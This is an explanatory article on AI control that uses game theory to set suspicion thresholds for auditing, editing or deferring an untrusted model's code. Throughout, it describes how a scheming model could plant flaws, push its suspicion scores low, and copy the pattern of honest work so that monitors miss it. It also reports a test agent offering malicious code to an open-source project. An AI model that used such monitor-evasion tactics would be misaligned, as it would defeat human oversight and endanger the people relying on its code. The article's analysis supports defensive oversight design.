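# Choosing deferral and editing thresholds by game theory when overseeing an untrusted AI

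## The overseer, the untrusted model and the choice of response

Deferral and editing thresholds are settings in a system for supervising an AI model that its operator does not trust. A monitoring program scores each of the model's outputs for how suspicious it looks. The operator starts altering outputs at the editing threshold, and at the deferral threshold starts discarding them and giving the task to a weaker model. A model that is working against its operator can adapt to these thresholds, so the chance of harm at a given score can change. If that chance were fixed, the operator could choose the thresholds by weighing trade-offs. Because it can change, the choice calls for game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides.

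Computer code is the everyday case. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the share had passed 90% by September, and that engineers were spending more of their time directing and reviewing. When an engineer asks the model for a change to a login page and it returns two hundred lines, somebody has to decide whether those lines go into the product. They are nearly always fine, but a model could plant a flaw on purpose.

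Nobody knows well how likely that is. In one risk document, Anthropic considered models that write a large amount of critical code and might exploit that position. It rated the overall risk very low, though higher than for earlier models. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In July 2026 an AI agent under test offered malicious code to a real open-source project, and a human maintainer refused it. But according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test ran with open internet access and some safety filters off, so the incident doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. The overseer must therefore choose a policy without knowing whether the model is hostile.

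The *overseer* is the player who sets that policy. The *attacker* is the player who chooses harmful outputs to do the most damage under that policy. The *untrusted model* may be an attacker or honest, and the overseer plans for the case where it is an attacker. The *trusted model* is a weaker model, or a person, that the overseer assumes is not working against it. Each output has a *suspicion score*, which should rise with the chance that the output is harmful. A *threshold* is the score at which the overseer moves from one response to the next.

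The overseer has four possible responses. It can *release* the login change as it stands, which takes no further work but gives no protection. It can *audit* the change by sending it to a reliable reviewer, who passes sound code intact and stops harmful code. Such reviewers' time is scarce, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Automated review is plentiful but catches only some problems. When Anthropic looked back over past incidents on claude.ai, it found that an automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them.

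*Editing* keeps the change but alters it to remove some of the possible harm, for instance by deleting a network connection that the login page doesn't need. The edit may miss some of the harm, and it may also remove some legitimate work. *Deferral* discards the change and has the trusted model write it from scratch. This removes anything harmful that the untrusted model inserted, but also loses anything it did better than the trusted model could.

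Somebody has to set the rule in advance, because there are too many actions to judge case by case. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A screen checked every action before it ran. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total.

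### Safety and usefulness

A policy needs to be measured on both safety and usefulness. *Safety* is measured by the expected harm that gets through when the model is trying to do damage, with less harm meaning more safety. *Usefulness* is the value of the honest work that remains after the policy is applied.

In an invented example, an honest code change is worth 1, and a harmful one does 10 units of harm if the overseer releases it. Editing halves the harm but itself subtracts 0.1 from the overseer's payoff. Deferral removes the harm but itself subtracts 0.4. The monitor scores each change low, middle or high, and the overseer releases the low ones, edits the middle ones and defers the high ones. Of the honest changes, 90% score low, 8% middle and 2% high. Of the harmful ones, 30% score low, 30% middle and 40% high.

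The average harm from an attack is then 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.5. Honest work loses 0.08 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.016, so it keeps 98.4% of its value.

The first figure covers only attacks and the second only honest work, so neither depends on how common attacks are. Combining them into a single score would require the probability that the model is hostile, which the overseer doesn't know. A single score would also make bad policies look better than they are, since almost any policy does well on average if attacks are rare enough.

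Policies are measured on both harm and usefulness, so one is not always better than another. Deferring everything reduces harm to zero and usefulness to 60%, while releasing everything keeps usefulness at 100% but allows the full harm of 10, so neither is better on both measures. Editing everything gives harm of 5 and usefulness of 90%, and the policy with three bands does better on both. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of policies that no other policy beats in this way. Among these policies, safety cannot rise without usefulness falling, or the reverse. Editing everything is not on the frontier, at least while the attacks keep those scores.

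### The vocabulary of games

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) and *Games for AI Control* (Griffin, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) both model AI oversight as a two-player game, using concepts much older than AI. Griffin, Thomson and colleagues searched their game for Pareto-optimal policies.

A *best response* is the strategy that does best for one player, given the other player's strategy. If the overseer releases everything that scores low, the attacker's best response is to submit harmful code that scores low. A *mixed strategy* is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities, such as sending each low-scoring change to the reviewer with a probability of one in twenty. In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is the other's loss, so harm of 10 counts as minus 10 for the overseer and plus 10 for the attacker.

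A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose an attacker can tamper with one of two equally valuable files and a reviewer has time to read only one. If the reviewer always reads the same file, the attacker does better by tampering with the other, and if the attacker always tampers with the same file, the reviewer does better by reading that one. In the only equilibrium, each player picks a file at random, with equal probability.

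In a *Stackelberg game*, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. Airport security is the standard example. Police at Los Angeles International Airport use a system to randomize road checkpoints and dog patrols, assuming that an attacker will watch the pattern before choosing where to strike.

Going first can be worth a good deal, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, show with a small game. The leader picks *a* or *b*, the follower picks *c* or *d*, and the leader's payoff stands first in each cell:

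| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Whatever the follower does, *a* earns the leader one more than *b*. If both move at once, the leader plays *a*, the follower answers with *c*, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead publicly commits to a coin toss between *a* and *b*, both of the follower's options are worth 0.5 to the follower. By the usual convention, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour (a little extra weight on *b* would make the preference strict), so the follower plays *d* and the leader earns 2.5, the average of 3 and 2. The leader does better despite sometimes playing *b*, because the follower sees the commitment and switches from *c* to *d*.

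This advantage disappears in finite two-person zero-sum games, where, as Korzhyk and colleagues note, the Nash and Stackelberg solutions coincide. Oversight is not strictly zero-sum, because the overseer minds losing honest work as well as suffering harm. But the loss of honest work depends only on the overseer's policy, so it doesn't affect which attack is best, and the game can be solved as if it were zero-sum. That holds only if the attacker cares about harm and nothing else. If it also wants to avoid discovery or the effort of preparing some attacks, the equivalence fails and the order of moves matters again.

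The Stackelberg form is the cautious choice for oversight because the overseer has to write its policy as software before the outputs arrive, and may not be able to keep it secret. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) uses the same form to study a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records, because an audit scheme should protect the hospital even when everyone knows how it works. The attacker also needs little information to respond well, since it must know the policy but not what the overseer values.

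### Thresholds for a fixed probability of harm

Before any strategy enters, there is a simple benchmark. Suppose that an output is harmful with a known probability p, and that nothing the overseer does will change p. Keep the figures from above, and count the cost of editing or deferral whether or not the output turns out to be harmful. The expected total loss is then

- 10p for release,
- 0.1 + 5p for editing, since half the harm remains,
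- 0.4 for deferral, whatever p is.

Editing is better than release when 0.1 + 5p < 10p, which simplifies to p above 2%. Deferral is better than editing when 0.4 < 0.1 + 5p, which simplifies to p above 6%.

| Chance of harm (p) | Release | Edit | Defer | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | release |
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | release or edit |
| 4% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | edit |
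| 6% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | edit or defer |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | defer |

Without editing there would be one threshold, at 4%, where release and deferral cost the same. With editing there are two. If the harm is H, editing removes a share r of it at cost e, and deferral costs d, the thresholds are e/(rH) and (d − e)/((1 − r)H). There is a range where editing is the best choice only if e is less than r × d, which here is 0.2. If editing cost exactly 0.2, both thresholds would be 4%. The table omits audits because they are limited by the number of reviewers, which a fixed cost per output does not capture.

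Doctors have used this arithmetic since 1980 to choose between sending a patient home, ordering a test and starting treatment. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the two probabilities of disease that mark the boundaries between these options. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) derives the boundaries for tuberculosis in the same way, by setting expected values equal. There too, a middle option splits one threshold into two.

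Their review also shows that thresholds set by intuition can be far from calculated ones. The calculated threshold for treating tuberculosis of the lungs is about 2–3%, but doctors who estimate it by intuition say 20–50%. One explanation de Rooij and colleagues offer is that doctors count a death from needless treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease, a view that may be defensible or simply mistaken. An overseer who sets thresholds by intuition could also set them above the calculated values, since engineers will notice and complain when an edit breaks a good change, while a planted flaw can go unnoticed for months.

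Chow's rule, from 1970, is a similar rule for automatic classifiers that may decline to answer. The penalty c for declining sets the cut-offs. If c is 0.2, the classifier says yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, no when it is below 0.2, and declines in between. Research on learning to defer builds on this idea. The rule is optimal only for someone who knows the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). This objection is weakened by a point in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), that the rule needs only the side of the cut-off on which the probability falls, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer. An overseer could likewise use a rough estimate of p, provided that p did not change.

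### When the attacker chooses the scores

The overseer sees only a score, so it has to estimate p from the share of past outputs with that score that were harmful. If 100 of 10,000 code changes are harmful, the scores given earlier put 8,910 honest changes and 30 harmful ones in the low band, so p there is 0.3%. In the middle band, 30 of 822 changes are harmful, so p is 3.6%, and in the high band, 40 of 238 are harmful, so p is 17%. Under the benchmark, the overseer should therefore release the low band, edit the middle band and defer the high band, which is the policy that held the average harm of an attack to 4.5.

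An adversary adapts to the overseer's thresholds, whereas moving a doctor's threshold doesn't change how common tuberculosis is among patients with a given cough. In the hospital that Blocki and colleagues describe, the number and type of privacy violations depend on what employees stand to gain from them, given the audits. An attacker who knows the overseer's policy and has full control over how its code scores will rewrite all 100 harmful changes until they score low. Full control is the worst case, since some kinds of harm may be hard to disguise. In the low band, p rises to 100 out of 9,010, or 1.1%. This is still under 2%, so under the rule the overseer releases these changes. The harm from each attack rises from 4.5 to 10, while the overseer continues to edit and defer 990 honest changes and catches no harmful ones.

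Estimating p again does not help. The middle and high bands now contain no harmful changes, so under the rule the overseer would release those as well, and the attacker could go back to them. If the attacker had sent 300 harmful changes instead of 100, all scoring low, p in the low band would be 3.3%. The overseer would then edit the least suspicious code and release the most suspicious, and the attacker's best response would be to look as suspicious as possible. If the overseer keeps re-estimating p after each move by the attacker, their strategies never settle, which is one reason to consider randomized thresholds.

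The frontier also shifts when the attacker adapts. Against attacks with fixed scores, the three-band policy beat editing everything on both harm and usefulness. Against the adaptive attacker, it lets through harm of 10 at 98.4% usefulness, while releasing everything lets through the same harm at 100% usefulness. Editing everything still limits harm to 5.

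## How an adaptive attacker changes the best threshold

At a Nash equilibrium, neither the overseer nor the attacker could do better by changing strategy alone. The *inspection game*, in which one player can break a rule and the other can check, is small enough to solve by hand. Work on it began with arms control in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

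### The inspection game and its penalty paradox

The attacker submits either honest work or a harmful output, called a violation. The overseer either checks the output or releases it unchecked. A check always finds a violation and stops the harm, but each check lowers the overseer's payoff by c. If the overseer releases a violation, it loses L and the attacker gains g. If it catches one, the attacker incurs a penalty F. For an AI model, the penalty might be that the operator withdraws it, ending its chances of doing harm later.

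Take g = 2, F = 8, c = 1 and L = 20. The overseer's payoff stands first in each cell:

| | Honest work | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Check | −1, 0 | −1, −8 |
| Release | 0, 0 | −20, 2 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the overseer always checks, the attacker does best by working honestly. The checks then find nothing, so the overseer stops checking. The attacker now gains by committing violations, which gives the overseer a reason to check again. In equilibrium both players must choose at random.

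Suppose the overseer checks a share y of outputs. The attacker's average payoff is (1 − y)g − yF from a violation and 0 from honest work. The attacker will mix the two only if these payoffs are equal, which gives y = g/(g + F). Suppose also that a share x of outputs are violations. The overseer loses xL on average by releasing an output and c by checking it, so it will mix the two only if x = c/L. With these numbers, the overseer checks 2/10 = 20% of outputs, and 1/20 = 5% of outputs are violations.

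If the penalty F rises from 8 to 18, the check rate falls to 2/20 = 10%, but the violation rate stays at 5% because F does not appear in its formula. Each player's probability has to leave the *other* player indifferent, so it depends on the other player's payoffs. If the overseer kept checking 20% of outputs under the harsher penalty, the attacker would expect to lose by violating and would stop. The overseer would then lose 1 on every check without finding anything, and would check less often until the rate reached 10%, where the attacker is again indifferent.

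So the harsher penalty halves the share of outputs checked but leaves the attack rate at 5%. The harm that gets through rises from 5% × 80% × 20 = 0.8 per output to 5% × 90% × 20 = 0.9. The loss from checking falls by 0.1, so the overseer's total loss stays at 1 per output.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) credits the result to Tsebelis, who used it to illustrate the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" of treating a strategic opponent as a fixed risk. If the model is an attacker, an overseer who sets thresholds from a fixed probability of harm makes this mistake.

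Ishikawa and Fontanari also tested whether the paradox survives when players learn by copying. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who occasionally imitate peers with higher payoffs. In an infinitely large population, the rates of crime and inspection would circle the equilibrium, and crime would still average c/L. In a finite population, chance eventually ends the cycle, with all citizens behaving the same way and all inspectors behaving the same way. The cycle usually ended with no crime when penalties were very high or, surprisingly, when they were only just large enough to cancel the gain from the crime. Intermediate penalties did worst. An attacker who can read the policy and work out a best response is closer to a player in the original game than to these imitators.

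In that game, the overseer can reduce violations by changing its own payoffs. Halving the cost of a check halves the violation rate to 2.5%. If the checker is a separate person or model, a bigger reward for each catch also lowers the rate. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this to two language models in training, a solver that writes code and an auditor that decides whether to challenge it. Their equilibrium has the same form, and punishing the solver more heavily again weakens the auditor's incentive to check. They therefore adjusted both models' rewards as behaviour changed, and cut false or made-up answers on a programming benchmark by as much as 52% compared with their best baselines. Their auditor stops checking when the expected reward is too low, but an overseer who sets the check rate in software can keep checking anyway.

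### Committing to a check rate

Suppose the overseer announces that it will check 20% of outputs and uses a random number generator to enforce the rate. If the attacker is indifferent between violating and working honestly at that rate, checking slightly more than 20% makes honest work strictly better for it. Building on work by Maschler in 1966, von Stengel (2014) proves in *Recursive Inspection Games* that this holds generally. When the overseer commits to the check rate it would use in simultaneous play, the attacker complies instead of violating some of the time, which raises the overseer's payoff and leaves the attacker's unchanged.

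| | Penalty 8 | Penalty 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Check rate, with or without commitment | 20% | 10% |
| Violations, simultaneous play | 5% | 5% |
| Overseer's loss per output, simultaneous play | 1 | 1 |
| Violations, with commitment | 0 | 0 |
| Overseer's loss per output, with commitment | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Commitment cuts the loss by four fifths and restores the penalty's usual effect. Nobody violates at either penalty level, but the harsher penalty lets the overseer prevent violations with half as many checks.

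Commitment still helps when hostile models are rare, though by less. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is an attacker. Releasing an output then loses at most 2% × 20 = 0.4 on average, while checking it loses 1, so no single check seems worthwhile. An attacker who foresees this violates every time. Committing to the 20% rate halves the overseer's loss to 0.2 per output.

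When the overseer commits to a check rate, setting it slightly too low can greatly increase its loss. At a check rate of 21%, the overseer loses 0.21 per output. At 19%, a violation earns the attacker 0.81 × 2 − 0.19 × 8 = 0.1, so the attacker violates every time and the overseer loses 0.19 + 0.81 × 20, or about 16.4 per output. The overseer has to guess g and F, and a guess that makes the rate too low does far more harm than one that makes it too high. If the attacker's gain g is really 3, the rate must be at least 3/11, or about 27%. A rate of 30% is enough in that case and adds only about 0.1 per output to the overseer's loss.

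The commitment is harder to keep than to make, because once the attacker complies, every check comes back clean and anyone looking at the budget will propose fewer checks. For this reason, von Stengel has the inspector use a "roulette wheel" with verifiable odds. The inspector is also the natural leader, since a player who is obliged to obey the rules can't openly commit to breaking them. Avenhaus and colleagues make leadership a central concept of their survey. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) reports that, under reasonable assumptions, announced procedures lead to legal behaviour even when checks can raise false alarms. A fixed stock of checks is a weaker deterrent, because in von Stengel's game of many rounds the inspectee complies while inspections remain and violates freely once they run out.

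### A game with thresholds

The inspection game has only one kind of violation, so it yields a check rate but no threshold. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) gives the attacker a range of options with different rewards. For code, the options might be changes that reach one customer's records, one region's, or everyone's. Honest work sometimes needs each of these, but an attacker can do more damage with changes that reach more records.

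The overseer sees which option an output uses and decides whether to flag it. Write R for the attacker's reward from an option, D for what the attacker loses if the overseer flags it, A for the cost of flagging an honest output, and q for the probability that an output comes from an attacker. The payoffs are then:

- for the attacker, R, minus D if the overseer flags the option;
- for the overseer, the negative of the attacker's payoff, minus A × (1 − q)/q × the share of honest outputs that it flags.

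The factor (1 − q)/q is the number of honest outputs per attack. D counts as a gain for the overseer because detecting an attacker prevents the losses that its later opportunities would have caused.

This game is equivalent to a zero-sum game because whatever one side loses through detection, the other side gains. Games in which the attacker wants to avoid detection normally lack this equivalence. The overseer therefore gains nothing by announcing its policy first. Announcing first did help in the inspection game, because the penalty there hurt the attacker without benefiting the overseer.

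In equilibrium the attacker usually picks at random among several options, which it will do only if they all pay the same. If two of them have rewards R₁ and R₂, and the overseer flags them with probabilities π₁ and π₂, then

R₁ − Dπ₁ = R₂ − Dπ₂, so π₂ − π₁ = (R₂ − R₁)/D.

When an attacker uses two options, the one with the higher reward must also have the higher chance of detection, or the attacker would drop the other. The attacker avoids the options with the lowest rewards, and the overseer does not flag these because doing so would only raise false alarms. The chance of detection therefore never falls as the reward rises. This assumes that honest work sometimes uses each option. If honest work never uses an option, the overseer can flag it every time without raising false alarms.

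Because detection rises with reward, the overseer needs only threshold rules, which flag every option whose reward reaches some level, or flag nothing. With 20 options, there are 21 thresholds but more than a million (2²⁰) possible flagging rules, one for each subset of the options. The payoffs depend only on how often the overseer flags each option, and by choosing at random among thresholds it can produce any set of flagging probabilities that never falls as the reward rises. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that an overseer restricted to thresholds gets the same equilibrium payoff as one who can use every rule.

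However, the threshold has to be set on the attacker's reward, and a suspicion score may measure something else. In the example with three score bands, a harmful change did 10 units of damage whether it scored low, middle or high. The attacker's reward is therefore the same at every score, so the overseer should flag all scores equally often, which means ignoring the score. If the attacker fully controls its scores, the score helps the overseer only if the attacker must do less damage to lower it.

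### Building the random threshold

Suppose three options have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and D is 5. Each step in reward must raise the chance of detection by 1/5, or 0.2. If the overseer never flags reward 1, it must flag reward 2 with probability 0.2 and reward 3 with probability 0.4. The attacker's payoff is then 1 for every option, since 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 1 and 3 − 0.4 × 5 = 1.

To produce these probabilities, the overseer draws a threshold for each output:

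- 2, with probability 0.2;
- 3, with probability 0.2;
- above 3, so that it flags nothing, with probability 0.6.

An output with reward 2 is flagged only on the first of these draws, and an output with reward 3 is flagged on either of the first two. In general, the probability of drawing each threshold inside the range is the step in reward divided by D.

Whether detection should start from zero at reward 1 depends on the false alarms. Suppose that 60% of honest outputs use the option with reward 1, 30% use reward 2 and 10% use reward 3. Suppose also that there are ten honest outputs for each attack, and that A is 1. The overseer can then compare the random threshold with every fixed one:

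| Threshold | Attacker's best option | Attacker's payoff | Honest outputs flagged | Overseer's loss per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 | 0% | 3 |
| fixed at 3 | 2 | 2 | 10% | 3 |
| fixed at 2 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 5 |
| fixed at 1 | 3 | −2 | 100% | 8 |
| random | any | 1 | 10% | 2 |

A fixed threshold of 2 limits the attacker to the same payoff as the random threshold but flags four times as much honest work. A fixed threshold of 3 flags as much honest work as the random threshold but gives the attacker twice the payoff. Fixed thresholds do badly because the attacker stays just under them, so only honest outputs are flagged.

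Flagging reward 3 more often would add false alarms and only move the attacker to the other two options, which give it the same payoff. The defender therefore flags nothing 60% of the time, even at the highest reward, which Dritsoula and colleagues call somewhat counter-intuitive.

The random threshold also keeps the attacker's payoff at or below 1, so the overseer's loss cannot exceed 2 per attack. These limits hold whether or not the attacker plays optimally.

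### Why the attacker imitates honest work

The attacker's mix follows from the overseer's payoffs, as in the inspection game. Let a be the share of attacks that use some option, and h the share of honest outputs that use it. Flagging the option gains the overseer D × a per attack and costs it A × (1 − q)/q × h in false alarms. The overseer will flag it only some of the time if gain and cost are equal, so

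a = (A/D) × (1 − q)/q × h.

In the example this comes to 2h. The attacker makes 60% of its attacks at reward 2 and 20% at reward 3, the same three-to-one ratio as in honest work. The other 20% are at reward 1, where the overseer never checks. Since 60% of honest outputs have reward 1, the attacker matches the honest proportions only between rewards 2 and 3.

If the attacker used reward 3 more often than this, the overseer would gain by flagging it every time, and the attacker would then lose by choosing it. If the attacker used it less often, the overseer would stop flagging it, and the attacker could safely earn 3.

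This imitation defeats the fixed-probability rule. For every ten honest outputs and one attack, an average of 3 honest outputs and 0.6 attacks have reward 2, and 1 honest output and 0.2 attacks have reward 3, so the chance that an output is harmful is 1/6 at both rewards. An overseer who knew only that chance, and who gained 5 from a catch and lost 1 from a false alarm, would flag whenever the chance was above 1/6. The attacker keeps it at exactly 1/6, where the rule doesn't determine whether to flag. Logs of past outputs would show the same risk at rewards 2 and 3, so the overseer couldn't learn from them to flag one twice as often as the other.

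Dritsoula and colleagues also computed larger cases. With 101 reward levels from 0 to 100 and a detection cost of 120, the overseer picked each threshold inside its range with probability 1/120, and the attacker's choices followed a truncated, rescaled copy of the honest distribution. When they raised the cost of false alarms, the overseer moved to higher thresholds and the attacker followed by choosing higher rewards. When they made the rewards very large compared with the detection cost, the attacker always took the largest reward, even though it was certain to be detected.

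They also gave the defender a second signal to classify on, which helped a good deal while the attacker did not know about it. Once the attacker knew and both sides had adjusted, most of the benefit disappeared, though the defender still did better than with one signal. An overseer who tests a new monitor against attacks that predate it will therefore tend to overrate it.

### What the classification game assumes

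The most important limit that Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge in their model is that the attacker keeps the reward even after detection. They consider this reasonable for fake news, or for a malicious app that has already taken its users' data when the store removes it. The assumption is wrong for spam, where a filtered message earns the sender nothing. Whether it holds for code depends on when the code is checked. A scan of software already in use finds flaws after they may have done damage, while a review before release stops them first.

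This assumption affects which threshold is better in the example. Against the random threshold, the attacker's average reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2, but its payoff is only 1 because the penalty for detection averages 1. An overseer who measures safety by the harm that gets through should count the full 2. By that measure, the fixed threshold of 2 is safer because it limits the harm to 1, though it flags 40% of honest work. The random threshold is better only if catching an attacker prevents later losses of 5.

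If a flag also blocks the harm, the attacker loses R + D when an attack is detected. Equal payoffs of 1 at rewards 1, 2 and 3 then require detection probabilities of 0, 1/7 and 1/4 instead of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Detection still rises with reward, and a random threshold can still produce it, but equal increases in reward no longer require equal increases in detection. The attacker's imitation also becomes less exact. With the other figures unchanged, about 43% of attacks use reward 2 and 12.5% use reward 3, because each catch at reward 3 is now worth more to the overseer.

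The detection cost must also be the same for every attack and equal to the overseer's gain. Tax fines usually don't meet the first condition, because they grow with the amount hidden. Dritsoula and colleagues expect that their method could handle a varying cost if someone found a suitable ranking of the attacks. The method also assumes that both players know all the payoffs and what honest work looks like, that they meet only once, and that there is only one type of attacker. With several strategic types, the game would no longer reduce to a single matrix. The overseer can only flag or not flag, and adding a third response would require a linear program.

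### Fixing the false-alarm rate

The overseer rarely knows q, the chance that an output comes from an attacker, and may find it hard to judge how much harm a false alarm does. The *Neyman–Pearson* approach to detection, from 1933, requires neither estimate. The overseer fixes the share of honest outputs that the detector may flag, then chooses the detection rule that catches the most attacks within that limit.

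Applied to the three options above, it asks how low the overseer can push the attacker's best payoff for a given share of honest outputs flagged:

| Honest outputs flagged | Detection at rewards 1, 2 and 3 | Attacker's best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 3 |
| 2% | 0%, 0%, 20% | 2 |
| 6% | 0%, 10%, 30% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0%, 20%, 40% | 1 |
| 30% | 20%, 40%, 60% | 0 |

A false alarm rate of 2% lowers the attacker's payoff by 1. Lowering it by another 1 takes a further 8 percentage points of false alarms, and the last reduction of 1 takes 20 more, because the overseer has to start flagging options that honest work uses more often. At a false alarm rate of 30%, the attacker gains nothing by attacking. The table alone doesn't determine which row the overseer should choose, but an overseer with a limited number of reviewers may have little choice.

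Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, study what evasion does to such a detector when disguise has a cost. An attacker sits between the user and the detector and can change the messages that pass. The cost of doing so is a number λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the altered messages depart from their original distribution. If the detector does not expect any tampering, the attacker's best move is to shrink the probability of every message that would raise a flag by the factor e^(−1/λ), and to spread the difference over the messages that would pass. A detection rate of P falls to

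Pe^(−1/λ) / (Pe^(−1/λ) + 1 − P).

In the three-band example, flagging only the high band flags 2% of honest changes and catches 40% of harmful ones. The share of harmful changes caught falls to about 20% when λ is 1, 8% when it is 0.5, and 0.4% when it is 0.2, while the share of honest changes flagged stays at 2%. If disguise carries no penalty, the detector catches no harmful changes.

Hu and colleagues compare this with a detector that knows about the attacker and works out what an altered message implies. The attacker responds by mixing the two kinds of message over a middle range so that the evidence there is exactly at the detector's threshold. This is the same strategy as holding the chance of harm at 1/6. In a case study, the aware detector still caught more attacks than the unaware one at the same rate of false alarms. The study used 25,193 connection records from a simulated US Air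 Force network and looked only at whether a login failed, which happened in about 97% of intrusions and 29% of normal connections. Few monitors of AI-written code will have such a clear signal, so the ranking of the detectors is more useful than the size of the gap between them.

When disguising an attack carries no penalty (λ is zero), however, even the aware detector catches nothing unless its threshold for the evidence is unusually low. That threshold rises with the ratio of normal users to abnormal ones, so it will be high when most outputs are honest. Making attacks harder to disguise may therefore help the overseer more than moving the threshold.

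### Committed audit risk

Hu and colleagues treat the disincentive to disguise as fixed, but an overseer can increase it by auditing. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows this for *strategic classification*, the study of how people change their data when a decision depends on it. In earlier models, the decision-maker could adjust only the scoring rule, so they had to reduce the weight of any informative feature that was easy to fake, or drop it. This paper also lets the decision-maker commit to an audit rate for each feature and a penalty for faking it.

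In the paper's example, a loan applicant can qualify honestly by earning a credential at a cost of 0.6. Faking an income figure costs 0.3, and faking a statement of assets costs 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant and getting caught is worth −1, so getting caught lowers the payoff by 2. At an audit rate of 5%, the expected loss adds 0.1 to the cost of each fake, so the applicant fakes the assets at a total cost of 0.3. At 40%, it adds 0.8, so both fakes cost at least 1 and the applicant earns the credential instead.

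An audit deters faking when the chance of detection times the amount at stake is at least what the fake saves over the honest route. Faking the assets saves 0.4, so an audit rate of 20% is enough, and 15% is enough for the income figure. The same condition holds in the committed inspection game, where a violation gains g over honest work and detection takes away g + F, so the required rate is g/(g + F).

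This is a reason for an overseer not to discard evidence just because a model could fake it. A monitor might reasonably rate a code change as less suspicious when it comes with a report of passing tests. An attacker could forge the report, but if the overseer reruns the tests often enough, forging no longer benefits the attacker and the monitor can keep using the reports.

More auditing can make things worse, because audits sometimes accuse the innocent. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that, when deterrence is valuable enough, accuracy peaks at the lowest audit rate that deters faking. Auditing more than that catches nobody new and wrongly flags more honest applicants. At high enough rates, qualified people stop applying. Together with the cliff in the inspection game, this result suggests setting the audit rate only slightly above the deterrent rate.

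Frequent audits with mild penalties can deter as well as rare audits with harsh ones. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare audits and harsh penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers more detection and milder penalties. An overseer that withdraws a useful model after a false alarm bears much of the harm itself, so its preferences are closer to the planner's.

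Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the applicant knows the audit rate. If the decision-maker conceals it, the applicant responds to a guess, and if that guess is below the true rate, the same amount of auditing deters less. Hiding the rate therefore doesn't help the decision-maker in their model, though an overseer must still hide which outputs it will audit. They allow that concealment might help where people dislike unknown odds, a case their one-shot game leaves out.

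Deterrence works only on an attacker with something to lose. When applicants differ in how much detection would hurt them, a single audit rate deters only those with the most to lose, and auditing enough to deter everyone may not be worthwhile. An AI model that expects its operator to replace it next month may have very little to lose. If it would lose less from detection than it would gain from the violation, no audit rate deters it, and the overseer can count only on the harm that its checks, edits and deferrals stop directly.

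## Computing the best mix of audit, editing and deferral

If penalties do not deter the attacker, the overseer can cap the expected harm from an attack at V, whatever score the attack receives, and then choose the policy that loses the least honest work within that cap. This is a *linear program*, which means the overseer minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Computers routinely solve linear programs with thousands of unknowns, and a person can solve a small one by hand.

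### The linear program

The overseer sorts outputs into bands by suspicion score. In each band it edits a share x of the outputs, defers a share y and releases the rest. Let h be the share of honest outputs that fall in the band, and H the harm that an attack in the band does if the overseer releases it. As before, editing removes half the harm and loses 0.1 of an honest output's value, while deferral removes all the harm and loses 0.4. The overseer chooses x and y in every band so as to

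- minimize the sum over the bands of h(0.1x + 0.4y),
- keep H(1 − x/2 − y) at or below V in every band,
- keep x and y at or above 0, and x + y at or below 1.

The sum is the share of honest work's value that the policy loses. The cap has to hold in every band because the attacker can pick the band. The attacker's mixed strategies need no separate caps, since the average harm over several bands cannot exceed the harm in the worst one. Von Stengel (2022) uses the same step in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* to turn any zero-sum game into a linear program.

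*Additively-Separable Sum Linear Programming Games* (Lahiri, 2025) studies games like the overseer's, in which one player's payoff is the sum of a transfer from the opponent (here, the harm) and a term that does not depend on what the opponent does (here, the lost honest work).

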